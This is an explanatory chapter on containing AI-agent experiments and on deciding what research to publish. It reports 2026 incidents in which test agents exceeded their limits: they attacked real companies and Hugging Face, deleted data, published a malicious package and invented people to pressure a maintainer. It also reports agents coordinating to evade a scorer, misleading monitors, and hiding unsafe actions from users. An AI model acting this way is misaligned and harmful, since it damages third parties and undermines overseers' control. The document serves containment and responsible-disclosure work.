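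## Running experiments with agents that can reach real systems

Agents can involve strangers in an experiment without anyone planning it, as happened with the AI Village's unwanted email. In 2026 this happened several times, with more serious results, during cybersecurity tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the testers was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models.

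The tests were versions of capture the flag. The tester hides a piece of data, the flag, on a computer in a simulated network and asks an agent to break in and retrieve it. Each attempt, called a run, can last more than a day. Testers often switch off the filters that stop released models from helping with cyberattacks, because they want to measure the most a model can do.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

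In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark, where each agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI assumed that it had isolated the agents from the internet and from one another. It also assumed that all the tasks were possible, but some were not.

The agents shared an internal service for installing software that was not designed to keep users apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some agents noticed traces of other agents on the service and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it within a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. They believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts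 to check how they had obtained the flag, and they put much of their joint effort into evading that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check.

The barrier to the internet failed because the models found a previously unknown software vulnerability. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that OpenAI later said credentials on four other platforms were also compromised. It describes the agents' aim as stealing test solutions, but METR, after examining their reasoning, thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

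METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They could not read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but METR says the account notes any omission that matters to its conclusions. The review did not cover the agents' earlier break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, so it is much better evidence of what the agents did than of why OpenAI's containment failed.

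### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its models had been taking tests built by Irregular, a security company. Anthropic assumed the test environments had no internet access, and every prompt told the model so. The environments did have access, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional.

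| Model | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Third parties |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs, because the company's web domain matched the fictional target's name | The company, whose user data the model downloaded and whose records it deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour | Fifteen systems that ran the package, one of them at a security company whose credentials the model then used |
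| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real | A company unconnected with the test |

The first cases Anthropic found involved three organisations. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models attacked a real website during a test supplied by Irregular, again because the site shared a name with a fictional target. A supplier's mistake can affect every developer that uses its tests.

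Telling the models that they had no internet access probably made things worse, since it gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. But it doesn't fully explain their behaviour. For its September assessment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

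### AISI's test

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and assumed they would use it only for that. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

The test involved seven models and 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, or used outside services in ways AISI had not approved. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but the maintainer had become the subject of an experiment without agreeing to it, much like the Linux developers in the Minnesota case.

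The prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named some systems they could not. According to OpenAI, the prompt did not explain what the agents could do with the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. This explains only part of the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody was watching the runs specifically for such behaviour. The misbehaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

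### Why containment can't depend on good behaviour

Suppose the university group with the security agent plans 200 runs, and the agent has a 3% chance of going out of bounds in each one. That rate is realistic. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of 35 runs, or 2.9%. Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

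If each of the 200 runs independently has a 97% chance of staying in bounds, the chance that all of them do is 0.97^200, or about 0.2%. The group should expect about six runs to include an out-of-bounds action.

To keep the chance of any such action below 5%, the group would need an agent with a rate of p per run, where

1 − (1 − p)^200 < 0.05.

This gives a p of less than about 0.026%, or one run in 3,900. Showing that an agent is this reliable takes far more work than the experiment itself. The group would need roughly 11,700 runs without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, because an agent failing at exactly the limit would have a 5% chance of completing that many runs without a failure. If one run failed, the group would need about 18,500 runs in total.

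The group would also need a sandbox for those 11,700 runs. Because it doesn't yet know whether the agent behaves well, the sandbox must hold even if the agent tries to get out. But the group could then run the original experiment in that sandbox, and would no longer need to prove that the agent is so reliable.

Instructing the model not to attack helps, but not enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's worst case in a simulation with no internet access. They stopped the original run just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although it usually said that attacking would harm a real person when asked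 separately. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 samples. This is a large improvement, but 12% is still hundreds of times the group's limit. An instruction in the original prompt might have worked better than one in a summary.

A very low rate doesn't prevent accidents either if there are enough runs. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that attacked real organisations, about one in 23,500. That rate is well within the group's limit, yet the agents broke into three organisations. The rate may have been much higher among runs that actually had an open connection, since Anthropic counted every run that could have had one.

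A sandbox that blocks 99% of out-of-bounds actions would reduce the group's risk across 200 runs from 99.8% to 5.8%. But sandboxes don't usually fail at random. In Anthropic's case, someone had left a connection open, and an open connection stays open from one run to the next. If the group has a 1% chance of making that mistake and its sandbox is otherwise perfect, it has about a 1% chance of an accident, but if the accident happens, it should expect about six runs to get out. Checking the settings before each batch would help more than making a good sandbox slightly stronger.

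The agents' behaviour may not be independent from run to run. Suppose the 3% average comes from 3% of tasks being broken, with the agent misbehaving every time it attempts one of those. If the group repeats a single task 200 times, there is only a 3% chance of any misbehaviour, but if the task is broken, the agent will misbehave in all 200 runs. Clean runs are also weaker evidence of safety, because 11,700 repetitions of one sound task give no information about the broken ones.

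Agents can also influence one another. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents recruited hundreds of others through the message board. When this can happen, a rate measured on isolated agents is too low. The group should spread its runs over many tasks, reset the environment after each run, and read the logs from a small batch before starting the next.

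### Steps for a careful experiment

After the accidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of these practices would also work in a university. The group with the security agent might run a careful experiment as follows.

1. State the question. The group wants to know whether its agent finds holes that existing tools miss. The agent can answer that on stored copies of software, without attacking anything in use.
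2. Choose the least capable model and the fewest permissions that will answer the question. The group can debug its setup with a small model. The agent needs to read and run code, but it doesn't need email or a means of payment.
3. Cut outside connections and log any that remain. Anthropic's default is a hardened sandbox that connects only to the model itself, with the access keys stored elsewhere. Testers should check this before every evaluation. They should also ask the model to look for a way out under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it finds one.
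4. Use fake data and accounts. For fictional companies, the group can use web addresses ending in .test or .example, which the internet's naming rules reserve so that no real organisation can own them.
5. Make sure the task is possible, and tell the agent what is in and out of scope. Anthropic recommends instructions ("You should not access the internet") over claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still makes sense if someone has left a connection open, whereas the claim becomes false.
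6. Name a person who watches the runs and has the authority to end them. An automated monitor can read everything and alert that person.
7. Fix the stopping rules in advance. For instance, any attempt to contact an outside address could end the run and pause the rest until someone understands what happened.
8. Write down whom to notify: the university's security office, the company that provides the model, and the owner of any system the agent reaches. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left there and to alert the users they had contacted.

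The monitor should check network activity as well as the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier cases, those that reviewed a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled them too. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A log of outgoing connections would have shown that the package went to a real registry.

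The second step is hardest for researchers who study dangerous capabilities, because a weak model can't show what a strong one can do, so AISI and the companies need to test frontier models. Many academic questions, such as whether a monitor catches a certain kind of mistake, don't require a frontier model.

These precautions take time. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the July accident and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Such a delay could be a serious problem for a doctoral student with a conference deadline, which is a good reason to build the sandbox well before the deadline.

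### What academic teams do

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) at Cornell studied what agents do when they meet an ordinary error, such as a missing file or web page. They ran each agent in a container, a closed-off software environment, and created the errors themselves. For the web tasks, they copied the home pages of ten researchers and served the copies from inside the container, so that a misbehaving agent would not bombard the real sites. They also built an email tool that only simulated sending.

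Agents behaved unsafely in 64.9% of 2,000 runs with errors, and in half of those cases they did not tell the user. The unsafe actions ranged from searching unrelated files to bypassing access controls. When a page was missing, GPT-5 in one of the agent systems planned or made unauthorised contact with third parties in 65 of 120 runs, so the fake email tool was a sensible precaution. The 64.9% figure depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as at least medium severity, based on guidelines written by human experts. The team also gave several of the agents full access to their containers, although it argues that many people use agents this way.

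The team adopted some of its containment measures after an accident during a trial run. An agent looking for a missing text file on a researcher's website moved on to the researcher's public code repositories and read every text file there, including a safety benchmark with requests for help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the team's account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved. The team dropped that website and tightened its setup. Using copies of ten people's home pages protected those people and kept the test realistic, but the agents could still reach the rest of the internet, including GitHub.

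The accident happened before the main study began, which suggests that a safety plan should cover trial runs too. Researchers can include such a plan in a preregistration, a public commitment to a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis made before they collect data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that studies of agents need preregistration more than most studies do. Another run takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can try many prompts and models and report only the combination that worked. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 ways to test whether an irrelevant starting number biases language models, and the results ranged from a strong bias to a strong reverse bias.

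Vaccaro's template has fields for the exact model version, the full prompts, limits on time and retries, the rules for excluding runs, and a history of pilot tests. She intends it to make results credible, but several fields would also help with safety. A reviewer who knows the model, the number of runs and the retry limit can do the calculation in the worked example. A team could add fields for the agent's permissions, the stopping rules and the name of the person monitoring the agent.

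The plan's rules for excluding runs should say that a run counts as an out-of-bounds action if the group ended it because the agent tried to leave the sandbox. If the group drops such runs as incomplete, the published results will make the agent look safer than it is.

Preregistration doesn't make a dangerous plan safe, so someone with relevant knowledge still has to read it. Publishing the details of a security test in advance may also help attackers or let the test end up in a model's training data. To avoid this, the research group could deposit a dated copy of the plan privately and publish it with the results. The group should also be free to tighten containment during the experiment, as long as it reports the change.

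### Containment levels modelled on biosafety

Biologists choose the precautions for each experiment from four standard sets, called biosafety levels. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, researchers studying viruses such as Ebola wear full-body suits or use sealed cabinets. The level depends on how severe the disease is, how it spreads, whether a treatment exists, and what the researchers plan to do. Anthropic borrowed the idea in 2023 for its AI Safety Levels, but those set precautions for a company's models, not for a particular experiment.

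Levels for agent experiments could depend on what the agent can do, what it can reach, and how hard the damage would be to undo. One possible version is this:

| Level | Example | Minimum containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small model edits files in a temporary folder | Ordinary container with logs |
| 2 | A capable agent browses copied websites | No outside connection except to the model; fake accounts; someone reads the logs after each batch |
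| 3 | A frontier model attacks dummy servers with its filters off | Hardened sandbox, tested by attempted escape; live monitor that ends runs; review of the plan by people outside the team |
| 4 | The same model needs the live internet | Connections to approved addresses only; a person on duty throughout; independent inspection |

Some testers have already moved in this direction. Anthropic has put its high-risk cybersecurity tests in stronger sandboxes and allows internet access only as an exception, and AISI now requires staff to justify internet access. The main advantage of fixed levels is that a student could look up the minimum precautions without being a security expert, and a reviewer could ask for a level by name.

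It is less clear who would certify that a laboratory meets a level. Many US universities have biosafety committees, and a similar committee that included the university's computer security staff could probably approve levels 1 and 2 quickly. Higher levels need outside inspectors. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that outside scrutiny increase with risk, from a company's own evaluation through independent assessors to the government, but it covers testing models, not containing the tests. AISI would be an obvious inspector, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to impose requirements and hopes instead to develop practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the international network it belongs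 to finished its first joint guidance on evaluating AI in July. Such guidance could help define the levels, but somebody would still have to inspect the laboratories.

Expertise does not guarantee safety either, since Irregular and AISI both specialise in these tests and both had accidents. A certificate would also go out of date quickly, because changing one setting can open a previously sealed sandbox. A certificate should therefore cover a specific setup and require a new check before each use.

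The comparison with biology fails in some important respects. Biologists usually know roughly how dangerous a microbe is before they choose a level, whereas the purpose of many AI tests is to find out how dangerous a model is. A new tool or a better prompt can quickly make the same model much more capable. AI agents can also search for flaws in their containment, which a virus doesn't do, and OpenAI's agents found one that no human had known about. A level based on last year's models may be too low, which is essentially the mistake AISI made about internet access. Teams should probably start a new model one level higher than they think it needs.

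Physical control is also weaker, since anyone can run an open-weight model at home without any precautions. Levels would bind only people whose university, funder or model provider required them. Even a careful university often can't seal an experiment completely, because commercial models run on the provider's computers and the agent must connect to them.

### Realism against safety

The usual argument for internet access is that a sealed test may not show what a model can do outside it. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, says in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that testers have to get as close as possible to the real threat. He and others suggest that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Irregular earns money from such tests, but the argument is reasonable. If a model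 can do much more damage with tools it finds online, a test without them will underestimate the danger.

Another problem with sealed tests is that good behaviour in them is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because a model may act differently when it recognises a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it was so aware of being in a simulation that they couldn't trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

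Bad behaviour in a sandbox is harder to interpret. Anthropic found that two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, partly because some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use. Their advice is better for decisions about containment, because Mythos 5 made the same statement on the real internet, and the package it published there ran on 15 real systems.

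AISI gave its agents access to the real internet but still could not establish when they recognised that their actions were real. It learned more about this from the later replays, which harmed nobody. But the replays were convincing partly because they started from the record of a real accident, which a team studying a new kind of behaviour won't have.

Researchers can often get most of the realism without the open connection. AISI wanted its agents to download tools, but a team could instead store many common tools inside the sandbox. If an agent needs something else, it can ask a person to fetch it. The group with the security agent mostly needs the real world to find out whether maintainers accept the agent's fixes. A member can send those fixes by hand to maintainers who have agreed to receive them, while the agent stays in the sandbox.

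## Deciding what to publish, release or hold back

A team that finishes a risky experiment without an accident still has to decide what to do with the results. Suppose the university group's agent has found 40 security holes in widely used software, ten of which existing tools had missed. The group can decide separately what to do with the list of holes, the code, the trained model and the paper explaining how the agent works.

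### Six choices and what they cost

| Choice | Can outsiders check the result? | Who can build on it? | Credit for the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Yes, fully | Anyone, including people who will misuse it | Immediate |
| Publish without some details | They can follow the argument but may not be able to repeat the work | Anyone able to fill in the missing part | Immediate, though reviewers may doubt the result |
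| Give access only to vetted users | Only those the team approves | The same people | Immediate for the paper |
| Release in stages | At first only for a weaker version | Anyone, but the strongest version comes last | Immediate for the first stage |
| Tell those who can fix the problem first | Yes, after a delay | Anyone, after the delay | Delayed, and a rival may publish first |
| Withhold | No | Nobody outside the team | None, unless the team can later prove its date |

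Teams often release some parts of a project and hold back others. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of AI companies, universities and civil society groups, advises researchers to consider the insight, data, model and code separately. Code that trains a model on one processor is less useful to a criminal than code that runs easily on hundreds. A team that offers its model through a website, without releasing the weights, can limit how much each person uses it.

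A team can also delay release until a date it announces in advance, or until an event such as another group coming close to the same result. A fixed date is usually better than a promise to publish "when it is safe", because an open-ended delay can become permanent without anyone having to admit it.

Partial release can fail in several ways. The Partnership on AI imagines a student who works out the withheld part of a paper from what the researchers published, and a conference that requires public data and so rejects a paper without it. Vetting people who ask for access also takes time, and it favours those the researchers already know.

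Early-career researchers have the most to lose from a delay in publication. One remedy is for the team to publish a cryptographic hash of its paper, a short string computed from the file. The string doesn't reveal the text, but once the paper appears, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the text hasn't changed. This proves that the paper existed when the hash was published, though not that its results are correct. The Partnership on AI also suggests that journals accept a paper and hold it until an agreed date, and that researchers show prospective employers a list of accepted but delayed work. Both ideas depend on journals and employers taking part.

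### GPT-2 and the first well-known staged release

OpenAI made staged release famous in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a paper and a version of the model with 124 million parameters, but held back the full version with 1.5 billion parameters, the training data and the training code. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

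Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. The company had let journalists try the full model but not most academics, which made the decision look like publicity. Hugh Zhang made a more substantial argument in *The Gradient*, comparing GPT-2 to Photoshop. People learned to distrust doctored photographs because everyone knew about the software, and he thought wide access to GPT-2 would teach them to distrust generated text too.

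The barrier to replicating the model also turned out to be low. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own model, the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding, and estimated that repeating the work would cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI's delay could still stop someone without that kind of money, but not a well-funded propaganda office.

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners had used the nine months to study the smaller versions. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's text an average credibility of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 for the previous version. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered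 too low to rely on alone.

The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle who was right. The model may never have been dangerous, the delay may have helped, or spammers may have used it without anyone noticing. The Cornell scores are more informative, because they show that the last step in GPT-2's release changed little. Staged release works only if people can learn about the next version from the one they already have, so it would work much less well for a model that gains a dangerous ability abruptly as it grows.

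### Openness, prudence and six recommendations

GPT-2 prompted researchers to ask how the whole field should handle publication. In *The Tension Between Openness and Prudence in AI Research* (2019), Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya started from the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, which calls for both openness and prudence. They argued that people disagree about publication because they hold different beliefs about the risks and put different values first. For example, someone who thinks criminals already have adequate tools will see little point in secrecy, while someone who thinks a release would give criminals a new ability may accept a long delay. Whittlestone and Ovadya therefore wanted researchers to consider the many options between full publication and silence.

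The Partnership on AI ran workshops on the subject and found similar disagreement. Some participants thought that consequences were not a scientist's business, and others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report what their paper contributes and why they did the work, its likely consequences, and how much computing power they used.
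2. Researchers should make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work.
3. Research leaders should review consequences earlier in a project.
4. Research leaders should commend people who identify possible harms.
5. Conferences and journals should include consequences in their criteria for peer review.
6. Conferences and journals should have a separate review process for papers that carry particular risks.

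Five years later, parts of this list are routine at NeurIPS, which has a checklist and ethics reviewers and asks reviewers not to punish authors for candour. The Partnership on AI is only partly responsible, because some of these practices came before its paper. The paper cites the 2021 NeurIPS checklist as an existing example, and Stanford's review of grant proposals began in 2020. The fourth recommendation has probably had the least effect, since not punishing candour is much weaker than rewarding it.

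The paper also warned that such measures could create a false sense of security. Nishi and colleagues' study of ICLR resubmissions supports that warning, since conferences adopted the procedures more readily than researchers changed their work. The Partnership on AI left for later another idea, creating expert bodies to advise on difficult publication decisions. Cryptographers set up something very similar in November 2026.

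### How much a release adds

People who decide what to release often ask about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little if the same instructions are in a library book. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence of how much risk the model adds. The analyst then asks how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. When they applied the procedure to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some of the steps.

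For the group with the security agent, the first estimate depends on which attacker it has in mind. Existing tools found 30 of the 40 holes, so the agent adds ten for an expert who can already use those tools. If the older tools need years of training and the agent needs one sentence of instruction, the agent adds all 40 for a beginner. The group probably knows little about any of the possible attackers.

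Properly measuring how much a model adds to what people can do with the internet alone requires an experiment with a comparison group. In January 2024 OpenAI gave 100 people tasks related to making biological weapons. Half could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale of accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment could not distinguish a small real effect from chance. These results are irrelevant to the models of 2026, but small effects are still difficult to measure because few universities can recruit hundreds of biologists for each release.

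The baseline also moves with each release. Suppose each new tool makes a certain attack 10% cheaper than the previous tool did, and each team considers that change too small to worry about. After ten releases, the attack costs about 35% of the original price (0.9^10). A team can partly correct for this by comparing its release with what was available two or three years earlier as well as with last month's best tool.

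### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A release can add a great deal of danger and still be worthwhile if it helps defenders more. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that publication favours defence when attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, when a solution exists, and when it can spread quickly. Security flaws in software often meet these conditions, because a company can write a fix once and send it to every customer. They warned AI researchers against assuming that their own results meet them too.

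Coordinated disclosure is the security field's way of helping defenders first. Someone who finds a security flaw privately tells whoever maintains the software, allows an agreed time for a fix, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. AI researchers have copied this practice where they could. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

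The right delay depends on how soon someone else will find the same thing. Suppose maintainers need three months to fix the group's 40 holes, and each hole has a 1% chance per month of being found independently by an attacker. Attackers would then find about one hole before the fixes are ready (40 × 3 × 0.01 = 1.2), whereas immediate publication would reveal all 40 to them. But if criminals already have a similar agent, the monthly chance might be 30%, and they would find about 66% of the holes within three months (1 − 0.7³), or 26 of the 40. The group should then press for faster fixes and perhaps warn users before the fixes are ready. The group can only guess at the monthly chance.

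Many AI results have no maintainer to notify. The Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits human eyesight, so no company can issue a fix. A researcher could tell people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one of them, and looking for the right people may reveal that the technique exists. Similarly, if a model with public weights has a flaw, the developer can correct only the next version.

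### The lattice results of 30 November 2026

Anthropic's recent work on cryptography shows how the same company handled findings with very different risks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, describes an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and another on a shortened version of AES, the most common cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so there was little reason to withhold the findings.

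The November results concerned more important systems. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are US post-quantum standards for encryption and digital signatures, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Their security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than earlier methods when the lattices are large enough. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published two weeks later.

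Some of the cryptographers who saw the drafts belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts from universities and industry. The panel issued its assessment on the day of publication. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack's running time, ignoring smaller factors, grows like

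n^(poly(k) · log n),

where *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice, *k* is the number of blocks, and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. For a fixed *k*, this is much slower growth than the exponential growth that cryptographers want an attacker to face. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by raising *k*, so the formula's main advantage doesn't apply to them directly.

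The formula also omits very large constants. If the whole multiplier in front of log *n* were 1, with logarithms to base 2, then *n* = 256 would give 256^8, or 2^64 operations, which is few enough to be alarming. The panel found that the attack would actually need far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from practical.

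Publication therefore gave defenders useful information while giving attackers almost nothing they could use. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Its three other papers strengthened the case for systems built on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may offer attackers fewer openings. The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level each application can support, and standardising alternatives based on different mathematics. The panel expects others to improve the attack but doesn't know whether they will make it practical.

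NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Writing for the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) had already explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. Outsiders could reach and defend these judgements because they had the papers.

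The preview lasted only two weeks, and Anthropic chose who received it. But it gave the public a competent outside opinion alongside the claim, which rarely happens when a company announces its own discovery. The panel also asked AI laboratories to publish their failed attempts, which systems withstood them, and how much effort they put into each. This request deserves more attention than it has received, because a failed attack is evidence of security only if people know how hard the attackers tried.

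### The discoveries that remained secret

News of a more serious discovery came a few days later. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and advises on protecting US government systems, and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The next day the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work. He had learned of it through classified channels and would not name the algorithms, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

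Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported these to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses. They also plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than intended.

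There is a good case for withholding the methods. A 90-day delay is too short when the fix is to replace cryptography throughout the internet, and as of June, the US government had given its agencies until 2035 to finish that job. Attackers are also recording encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later, and no update can protect those copies.

The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is weaker, because the official advice contained strong hints. The NSA told operators of sensitive networks which methods to remove. On the same day, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared this advice with the agency's usual recommendations. He concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. A capable foreign agency could make the same inference.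 Withholding the names mainly left ordinary system administrators guessing about what to replace first.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that, as a result, executives and experts posted fragments that may or may not have come from inside knowledge, while the cryptographers who had been briefed kept quiet. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that could take important systems offline. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, since an agency that reads other countries' messages may benefit from leaving such weaknesses unfixed. He would prefer NIST to speak for the government and wants cryptographers to be free to discuss the findings. A team choosing whom to notify about a weakness should also ask whether the recipient might benefit from leaving it unfixed.

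Secrecy may also have extended from research results to the research itself. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on breaking cryptography because the NSA asked them to, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said the agency was considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December 2026).

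OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide who sees such findings and when. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead. Both can be right in this case, because the government has a legitimate interest in a weakness that endangers its own networks, and a long pause also stops American researchers from finding the next weakness before someone else does. One source estimated that Anthropic lost nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

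### What a university group could do

Anthropic and OpenAI could consult the government closely, choose expert readers and start replacing their own systems. A professor and two doctoral students whose agent finds a weakness in a common signature scheme cannot easily do any of this. They may not know whether the weakness is real and may have a paper deadline in three weeks.

The group should first check the result without spreading it. It could run the attack on a version with a much shorter key, then ask one trusted cryptographer to repeat it. If the attack works at full size, the group can prove this without explaining the method by solving a challenge someone else sets, such as recovering a secret key created for the purpose. This gives experts a reason to take an unknown student seriously. The group should keep the details out of ordinary email and off commercial AI services, and publish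 a hash if it is worried about credit.

Next, the group must decide whom to tell about the flaw. If it is in one program, the group can write to the maintainers. If they don't reply, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help reach them, and it normally publishes 45 days after the first attempt at contact. A flaw in a mathematical standard affects thousands of programs at once, so the Cryptography Incident Review Group is a better place to start. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* reports that the panel will advise on responsible disclosure and on communicating with those affected. The panel is new, and nobody has yet seen how it would handle a finding from people its members don't know.

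Going straight to an intelligence agency has risks for academics. One of the Reuters sources said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Many university groups have non-American members, so a group should first talk to a university lawyer and agree on a publication date with everyone involved. It should also write down what would make it publish earlier, such as evidence that attackers are already using the weakness.

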